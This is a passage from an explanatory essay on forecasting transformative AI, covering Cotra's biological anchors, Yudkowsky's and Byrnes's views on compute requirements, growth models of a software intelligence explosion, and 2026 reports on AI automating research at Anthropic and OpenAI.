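F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to do what a person does in a second. Cotra sets F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14 in three of the four estimates. K × P^α is the number of training examples, where K and α (about 0.8) come from experiments on how much more data larger models need.

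H, the "horizon length", is her largest source of uncertainty. It measures how much experience the model must process before one can tell whether a change improved it. This takes almost no time for predicting the next word, but learning to run a long project might take a subjective year per example. At that length, one example requires 10^16 FLOP/s times about 3 × 10^7 seconds, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Her median for the long-horizon case is 10^38 FLOP, which implies about 3 × 10^14 examples, roughly one for every parameter.

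Examples of that length also raise the problem of serial depth. A model acting at human speed would need a year to finish one, however many others ran in parallel. Cotra notes that training would take too long unless the model took thousands of steps a second, rather than the few that match human speed.

| Anchor | How Cotra derives it | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds (32 years), times 1,000 because current methods learn less efficiently, then adjusted upward | 10^28 |
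| Neural network, short horizon | The formula above, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | The same formula with a long horizon, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million) | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with feedback after about a year | 10^38 |
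| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons: 10^25 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 |

Cotra adjusts the lifetime anchor upward, reasoning that if a small training run could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. The evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor was a tiny creature like a nematode worm, with a population of about 10^21, and that each creature performed 10,000 FLOP/s.

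She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would have been enough with 2020 methods, and a 90% chance for the evolutionary amount or less. She then forecasts growth in spending, falling hardware prices and gains in algorithmic efficiency. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022), her report gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

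### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks that no forecast of this kind can work. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, sets out the case as a dialogue, with invented lines for Moravec, for Open Philanthropy and for a confused bystander. He says that the date of general intelligence depends on three things:

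1. how much compute is available, which people can plot on a graph;
2. how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure;
3. how much compute they need at each level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing.

The compute available rises over time, while the compute required for general intelligence falls as knowledge grows. General intelligence arrives when enough compute is available to meet the requirement, but forecasters can project only the available compute. They can't infer the requirement from the brain, because the brain shows only what evolution needed, and evolution works quite differently from engineers.

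Yudkowsky compares forecasting general intelligence from computing power with forecasting it from energy use. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general intelligence will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects that if we understood how brains and future AI systems use computation, we would find those equally hard to compare. I'm not sure the analogy is that strong. Artificial neural networks and brains both learn by adjusting huge numbers of connections, so they may be more alike in how they compute than in how they use energy. He is right, though, that nobody has established a conversion rate between a brain's computation and an AI system's.

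He is also confident that a mind as capable as a human one could run on less compute than the brain uses, partly because the brain relies so heavily on parallelism. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists' rule of thumb is that anything the brain does in a moment of perception takes no more than 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing many things at once. A machine that does 1,000 operations in sequence each second can imitate one that does 1,000 in parallel, but the reverse often fails because later steps need earlier results. Some tasks should therefore take a brain far more operations than they would take a fast serial machine.

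This supports the claim that a more efficient design is possible, but it doesn't show when anyone will find one, or even that current AI is moving toward it. Language models run on chips that get most of their speed from parallel arithmetic, so the models use only part of the advantage he describes.

Yudkowsky's best historical evidence is the Netflix Prize, a contest for predicting how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. A researcher today would ask why the team didn't use the same compute for one larger model. At the time, he writes, larger neural networks gave little improvement and deeper ones didn't work at all, so people had more compute than their methods could use well.

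Cotra accounted for better methods by assuming that the compute required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects to treating progress as a steady reduction in the compute that a fixed method needs. He calculates that at Cotra's rate, someone with only 2006 techniques could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds this absurd, and expects the first general intelligence to use compute in some way that her formula doesn't describe.

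The natural defence of Cotra's estimate is that it sets a rough upper limit, because once somebody can afford to train a system the expensive way, they will use that method or a cheaper one found in the meantime. Yudkowsky answers that the expensive method may not work at all. He guessed that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would mostly stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

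### How the forecast turned out

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares both positions with what followed. Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of compute fairly well. Her large error was algorithmic efficiency. She had expected gains of about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual rate at 200%, or a factor of 3. Over ten years, the first rate makes methods about 14 times as efficient and the second about 59,000 times. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Putting the newer numbers into a later version of her model moves its date for general intelligence to about 2030. (The factor of 3 is itself only one of several estimates.)

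Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a harder goal. Alexander explains that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that old task, while more were left to find at the frontier.

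Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. He expected people to reach general intelligence well before 2050, either because deep learning paid off quickly or because somebody replaced it, and his shorter timeline now looks better than hers. But nothing has replaced deep learning. Alexander finds that the scaling laws have mostly held. He thinks the largest change was the move around 2024 to models that use more compute while answering, but he doesn't count it as the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. The guess about a plateau near GPT-4 has also done badly, since later models are far better. Those models use training methods that GPT-3 did not, however, so the guess may still be true of GPT-3's exact methods.

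I think this history favours a middle position on the main question. Compute turned out to be a usable measure of progress, which Yudkowsky had denied. But Cotra's date was wrong mainly because she underestimated how quickly people would improve the methods, which are part of design.

### One gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI based on the brain's learning methods might work, makes the strongest modern claim about how little hardware general intelligence needs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough for human-level thought at human speed. His estimate assumes that people already know how to build such a system and have had about three years to make it efficient. To count as human-level, the system must be able to invent science and technology as well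 as the mathematician John von Neumann did.

He starts from Carlsmith's numbers and moves each toward the low end. He thinks that 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15 and that the average synapse passes on closer to 0.1 spikes a second than 1. He allows 1 FLOP for each spike, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100, because on one plausible account synapses perform simple logical operations. These assumptions give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

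He then argues for a further reduction of perhaps a hundredfold. He compares copying the brain's neurons to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which takes far longer than multiplying them directly. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to run a perfectly faithful imitation of it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster, while looser imitations had run the same games well at 25 megahertz.

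Taken literally, the reduction would lower his estimate to 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s. He keeps 10^14 as what he calls a very conservative upper bound, and the RTX 4090 manages about 8 × 10^13. The hundredfold reduction is the weakest step, and he says he offers it without justification. The people who wrote the looser imitations knew what the console was computing, but nobody yet knows what the brain is computing, so the size of the reduction is a guess about a design that doesn't exist yet.

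Still, his 10^14 and Carlsmith's 10^15 differ only by a factor of ten, and a single modern chip can reach either. Many forecasters expected a much higher figure. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Those forecasts were for a system five years after its first demonstration, and they used a lower bar for human-level performance.

Yudkowsky goes further than Byrnes. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human engineers might eventually do it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts the claim about the 286, because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory and is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of a video feed. Yudkowsky guessed that people would need a hundred years, or perhaps a thousand,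 to get close to the 1995 version. So even on his view, a design that needs very little compute could take so long to find that it would not affect when general intelligence first arrives.

### Running a system, training it and finding it

Byrnes's figure is for running a finished system. Training one takes more compute, and how much more depends heavily on the design. Byrnes estimates that raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of a year of that engineer's work. He quotes an estimate from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million.

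Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference. He mentions one that he only partly accepts, which is that a brain, given its size, would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. On this account, the brain is a very large model trained on very little data, while developers train smaller models on far more text than anyone could read. If that's right, today's enormous training runs are partly a choice about how to use compute, so they are weaker evidence of a bad design than they seem.

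Suppose someone finds a design that learns as efficiently as a person and runs on one gaming card. Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s is slightly more than the card can do, so the card would need about 24 years to process twenty years of experience. A thousand cards could finish in nine days, but only if the learning could be divided perfectly among them. People learn many things in order, such as arithmetic before algebra, so a system that learned this way might not train much faster on a thousand cards than on ten. Better design would reduce the compute needed, but training could still be hard to parallelize.

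Finding the design takes computation too, separate from what is needed to run it. Cotra's evolution anchor can serve as an estimate of how much the search would take for people who know almost nothing and have to search blindly. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who insists on using biology should picture the requirement moving over time from the computation needed to evolve brains toward the computation needed to run one. He imagines that a researcher with an unlimited computer in 1960 might have had no quicker option than to evolve programs in a giant tournament, which would have taken about 10^43 operations. Knowing how to train networks by small adjustments reduced that number by a factor of about 10^10. On this view, knowledge and compute can replace each other, and McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about which would be easier to get.

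### Three objections

One objection is that chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers from memory. A critic commenting on Byrnes's post argued that a network like the brain has to fetch about one byte of stored information for each operation. That would mean 10^14 bytes a second, while the RTX 4090 can fetch only 10^12, so it would take about a hundred cards. The critic added that the card reaches its advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas most possible connections in the brain don't exist. Representing the missing connections as zeros would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s, or over a thousand cards.

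Byrnes replies that the brain stores much less information than its number of synapses suggests. He first estimated no more than about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says this hardly changes his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes is several times the card's own memory, so a single card would not be enough at that limit. I think the critic has the stronger argument here, at least for a system that works much as the brain does. The practical difference is still modest, because a thousand gaming cards is a small installation for companies that train models on a hundred thousand larger chips.

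A more serious objection is that the search for a design may take a lot of compute. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and much of the rest went to trial runs. If testing ideas requires large experiments, compute limits progress even when the final design needs little of it. Byrnes answers that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group could well find a much better method first. That is possible, but some improvements are hard to recognize at small scale. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the older architecture grew with scale.

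Byrnes himself lists this kind of problem first among the ways he could be off by a factor of a thousand or more. Researchers might miss some principle that the brain uses, make up for it with brute force, and still not have found it years after they reach human-level AI. The first generally intelligent systems would then need huge amounts of compute, even though a design that needed far less was possible.

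The success of scaling has changed more minds than any other objection. In 2023 Byrnes was quite confident that a system of von Neumann's ability would need important new ideas, though he allowed that a larger language model with a few additions might pass easier tests of human-level performance. Yudkowsky admits in his dialogue that he underestimated how well architectures would generalize without special adjustments for each field, and says AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 surprised him. Alexander, writing in 2026, reports that models are close to handling tasks that take people a day. Most people who put design first in 2021 would not have expected this from the same basic approach. It weakens the claim that general intelligence has to wait for a better design, though it doesn't refute the claim that such a design could do as much with far less computing power.

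### Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet

Some prominent researchers kept arguing for new ideas after scaling had succeeded, though they don't all mean the same thing. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and helped lead its early work on scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, though with big computers. He doubted that a hundred times more compute would transform everything. His opinion carries some weight because he did so much to make scaling succeed. However, his company, Safe Superintelligence, has less compute than the largest developers, so its success depends on ideas mattering.

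Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the current approach more completely. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't teach a system enough about how the physical world behaves or how to plan actions in it. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. These are also neural networks that need a lot of training, so he is arguing for a different design rather than for using little computing power.

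François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning puzzles, defines intelligence differently. In 2019 he proposed measuring it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that measure, a system that can do nearly everything after training on most of the internet might still be less intelligent than a child who picks up a new game in five minutes. Most forecasters define general intelligence only by whether a system can learn and do the tasks, so compute can make up for inefficient learning. Including efficiency in the definition rules that out, so design comes first almost automatically.

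## The view that many AI researchers working at once can speed up research

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over the search for better AI designs. Once a model can do the work of an AI researcher, a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. If one of those copies finds a way to run the model on less compute, the company can run more copies on the same chips.

### Trying several approaches at once

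The case for parallel research is older than modern AI. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied how the US Air Force developed new equipment and concluded that the Air Force might do best to run competing projects during the early, cheap stages. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a mathematical model of how many projects to run. He found that parallel projects make most sense when the advance is large, when nobody knows which approach will work best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. AI research often fits that description, since a small trial run is far cheaper than a final training run.

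Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, and takes a year to test. One team trying them in turn needs ten years on average to find one that works. Ten teams working at once have a 65% chance of finding one in the first year, 20 teams have 88%, and 40 teams have 98.5%. Extra teams save years, but going from 10 teams to 20 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 20 to 40 adds only about 11.

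Scherer (2007) refined this in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finding that more approaches are worth supporting when each is less likely to succeed. Running a batch of projects, then another batch if the first fails, earns more than running them all at once or one at a time, though going beyond two rounds adds little. This is encouraging for the hope of compressing decades of research into a few rounds, but it applies to approaches that people can list in advance. Much of research consists of ideas that nobody would have had without an earlier result.

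### How many researchers a company could run

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply the idea to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training a model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that finishes training can use the same chips to run many copies at once. As of early 2025, it could probably run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years as training runs grew. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software, and most of them don't work on the most advanced systems.

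A copy may not do as much work as a human researcher, however. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first fully automated systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to reduce that thinking time soon afterward. Their rough guess is that efficiency, which they think was doubling about every six months, would then double every month or two.

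Whether research keeps speeding up depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find. For example, an imaginary company has hardware that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. The table shows the next two doublings under different assumptions about how many papers each one takes.

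| | Papers needed for each doubling | Researchers at work | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements get harder quickly | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Improvements get harder slowly | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the first case, progress fizzles out. In the second, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so all the doublings together would take only eight months. Efficiency would then be infinite, except that there must be a limit to what fixed hardware can do. Forecasters call the second case a "software intelligence explosion", meaning that AI progress keeps accelerating itself through better software, with no increase in hardware.

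### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of process:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of equally good researchers. θ is a constant that makes the units work out.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks each year because the easy ideas have already been found. The parallelization exponent, λ, describes how much progress is lost to duplicated work and coordination. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

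Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ−1)·R^λ. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−(1−φ)). This increases as A increases only if λ is greater than 1 − φ, or in other words if

r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The returns to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, when research effort grows steadily. With λ = 0.7 and φ = 0.5, for example, r is 1.4, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%. If φ is 0.2 instead, r is 0.875, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7%. The imaginary company in the table has no duplication, so its λ is 1, and r is 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

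### How much extra researchers add

With everything else fixed, multiplying the number of researchers by n multiplies the speed of progress by n^λ.

| λ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 126 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

At λ = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in research effort makes research 126 times faster, even though seven-eighths of the added effort is wasted. Copies of a model are also cheap, so people who hold this view don't worry much about duplicated work.

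Davidson set λ to 0.7 in an earlier model of how AI might take off, and other forecasters have adopted that value. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Thomas Houlden use 0.6, citing the proverb that nine women can't make a baby in a month. These are reasonable guesses, but there is little evidence for them. Records of steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/(1 − φ). An r of 1.4 fits both λ = 0.7 with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.35 with φ = 0.75. Telling these apart would require cases in which a field suddenly gained or lost many researchers while nothing else changed.

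Even a good estimate from human research might not apply to AI researchers. Copies of one model may all produce the same ideas, which would lower λ, or they may share results faster than people can, which would raise it. A power law also implies that research speed rises without limit as the number of researchers grows, whereas Trammell argues that there is a ceiling.

Making each researcher think faster avoids the problem of duplicated work because it adds no researchers. Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They attribute half of software progress to researchers' thinking and half to compute for experiments, so they halve the exponents. The 30 copies then multiply the speed of progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8, and the faster thinking multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they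 give a factor of 15. On a logarithmic scale, about five-eighths of that gain comes from the faster thinking.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Forecasters can estimate r without knowing λ, by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's analysis of image classifiers, which gives 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software vary widely:

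- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of planning under constraints
- 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles

When Eth and Davidson include gains in capability and improvements made after training, their best guess is 1 to 4. But researchers made those improvements while their computers were getting faster. With fixed hardware, researchers would have less room to experiment, so Eth and Davidson lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

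Davidson and Houlden go through the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image classifiers | 1.4 |
| Doubled, because efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Raised for fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after training | 4 |
| Lowered because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lowered because researchers can't pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
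| Lowered because returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The upward steps multiply r by almost 3 and the downward steps divide it by more than 3, so r ends up close to its starting value. Each step rests partly on judgement, and a modest error in any of them could move r from one side of 1 to the other. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump.

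Another problem is that the estimate for image classifiers measures training efficiency, while the number of copies a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs the model. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model of the same ability by a factor of only two to four. Counting only gains in running efficiency, they put r at about 1 to 2.

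When r is only slightly above 1, the explosion is gradual. In their model, the pace of progress doubles p(1 − 1/r) times for each doubling of software, where p is λ multiplied by the one-half share they assign to researchers' thinking, or 0.3. At r = 1.2 the result is 0.05, so software must double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace doubles once. Most of the speed-up in their central case comes from the initial jump. They assume that full automation makes software progress about eight times as fast as before, within a range of 2 to 32. A year at that pace equals eight years of software progress at the earlier pace, or four years of overall AI progress, because they attribute half of the total to software.

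Davidson and Houlden's simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten do. The two researchers say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Whether many weaker researchers can replace a better one

The growth model counts all research effort in the same units, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, thinks this is implausible. He points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that, in the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a mediocre model could replace a brilliant one. Davidson and Houlden face this problem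 when they double r for capability, because they have to decide how many extra copies a smarter model is worth.

Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much it gets done per unit of compute on those tasks. A human has to do any task that the AI can't, however many copies of the AI are available.

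The remaining human tasks limit the whole. With L human researchers and a share a of tasks that AI can do, unlimited copies could raise research capacity to at most

L/(1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is 0, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions and the limit is L/(1 − a). This is Amdahl's law, with the human tasks as the serial part. In that case, when AI can do 90% of the tasks, research capacity can grow at most tenfold. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370-fold for the same share of tasks. He takes that value from a model of the whole economy, and nobody knows whether it suits AI research.

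Capability gains alone can't produce an explosion either. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient to run, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows. An explosion in Tadepalli's model therefore requires the returns to efficiency and to capability to each exceed 1.

He estimates efficiency by dividing the annual growth rate of progress by that of the number of researchers. He pools four estimates of progress into a gain of about 2.5 times a year, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4 times a year. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Much of the interval's width comes from the spread in the four estimates, which range from 9% a year to more than tripling each year.

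Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's measured task lengths, called time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines them with data on how long METR's test tasks take people, and assumes that longer tasks become rarer in a regular pattern. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software rather than more compute, and estimates a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

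Both central estimates are above 1, but when he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in only 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

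This answers the objection about Radford for research as a whole, but the objection still applies within each task. Tadepalli treats doing a task superbly as equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost. Choosing which directions to pursue is one of the tasks, and if AI became better at it than any person, this would appear in his model only as a gain in efficiency. The model therefore leaves out the main reason some people expect an explosion, which is superhuman research judgement. It also leaves out full automation and the possibility that compute for experiments runs short.

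### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, though none can yet design and build its own successor. In September 2026, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute estimated this share. They sorted the company's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted by staff time, and had Anthropic's own models rate how far AI had automated each one. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company has not published the ratings for individual tasks.

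If "led" meant that AI could do those tasks unaided, Tadepalli's formula would limit the gain in research capacity to about 2.2 times, even with unlimited copies. If AI could do 50% of tasks, the limit would be 5.9 times. A few copies could come close to the 2.2 limit, so for now the benefit of running more depends heavily on how many kinds of task they can do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts hours instead. Before June, its agents worked less than the humans in the research organisation did, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. If an agent's day were worth a researcher's day, total labour would be 4.1 times the human labour alone, and at λ = 0.7 progress would be 2.7 times as fast. But an agent's day probably isn't worth that much yet. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully needed at least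 one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

It's also unclear how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whose title refers to one of Anthropic's models, interprets this as researchers working about 40 times as fast. It considers that figure far too high and guesses about 5 times instead. At λ = 0.7, a company relying only on extra researchers would need ten times as many to match a fivefold gain in speed, and almost 200 times as many to match a fortyfold one.

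The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. This finding would support the view, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted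 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In one version of his calculation, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if compute doubles too.

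## The view that research must go through steps in order

Both sides of the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration assume that more research labour brings at least some more progress. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, thought that more labour could slow a software project down. His 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* contains what programmers now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks considered this an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, but some of his reasons for it also apply to AI researchers.

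One reason is that each newcomer to a team has to talk to everyone already on it, so n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 780 for forty. According to *Brooks's Law*, an entry in The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the benefit of splitting up work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating and merging it grows with the square of that number. Suppose every pair spends half an hour a week talking and everyone works 40 hours. Ten people then have 355 hours a week in total left for other work, forty have 820, sixty have only 630, and 81 have none.

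Managers avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If 81 people work in nine teams of nine, and only the team leaders talk across teams, they have 360 links instead of 3,240. But people may not hear about another team's result, and may spend weeks repeating it.

Brooks also counted the time it takes to train new people, divide the work again and test the system. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes his example of a late team of three, in which adding people produces "a poorer product, later" than keeping the three and changing the schedule.

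AI copies would need hardly any training, because a new copy starts with the same parameters as the others and can read the same notes. A person or program still has to divide the work and check that the pieces fit together. Copies can exchange messages much faster than people, but a million of them would have about 500 billion possible links, so they too would need a hierarchy or shared records. Brooks was also writing about projects already in trouble, so a company that planned for a million copies from the start would avoid some of the disruption he described.

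### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell's more general objection is that the standard growth model has no speed limit. At λ = 0.7, for instance, about 5.5 million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes. Models of this kind can give very early dates for a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years.

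Trammell finds unlimited speed implausible, and gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes. They have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to build the simulator first. Trammell claims that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can usefully work at that time. He doesn't think this sets a permanent physical limit, because future engineers with better tools and robots might rebuild the factory very quickly.

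He therefore replaces research effort in the model with the smaller of two quantities:

effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

Research inputs are the researchers and their equipment. Parallelization technology is whatever lets people or AI systems divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as the factory simulator or Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Trammell thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited research more than the technology did. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from records of past growth, because research rarely reached it.

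Automation could change that suddenly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. An AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as current ones. Tadepalli's limit on research capacity comes from tasks that only people can do, so it would disappear once AI could do all of them, but Trammell's ceiling would remain.

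What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

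The growth model's symbols give a simplified version of the condition. (Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, uses a network of technologies.) Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles the number of AI researchers and multiplies the ceiling by 2^m. Once there are more researchers than the ceiling allows, effective research grows as A^m instead of A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λm − (1−φ)), which increases with A only if

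m > (1 − φ)/λ = 1/r

The standard condition, r > 1, is the case where m = 1. The table uses λ = 0.7 and φ = 0.5, which gives r = 1.4.

| Each doubling of efficiency raises the ceiling by | Effect on the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | Rises by 15% |
| 80% | Rises by 7% |
| 64% | Stays the same |
| 40% | Falls by 11% |

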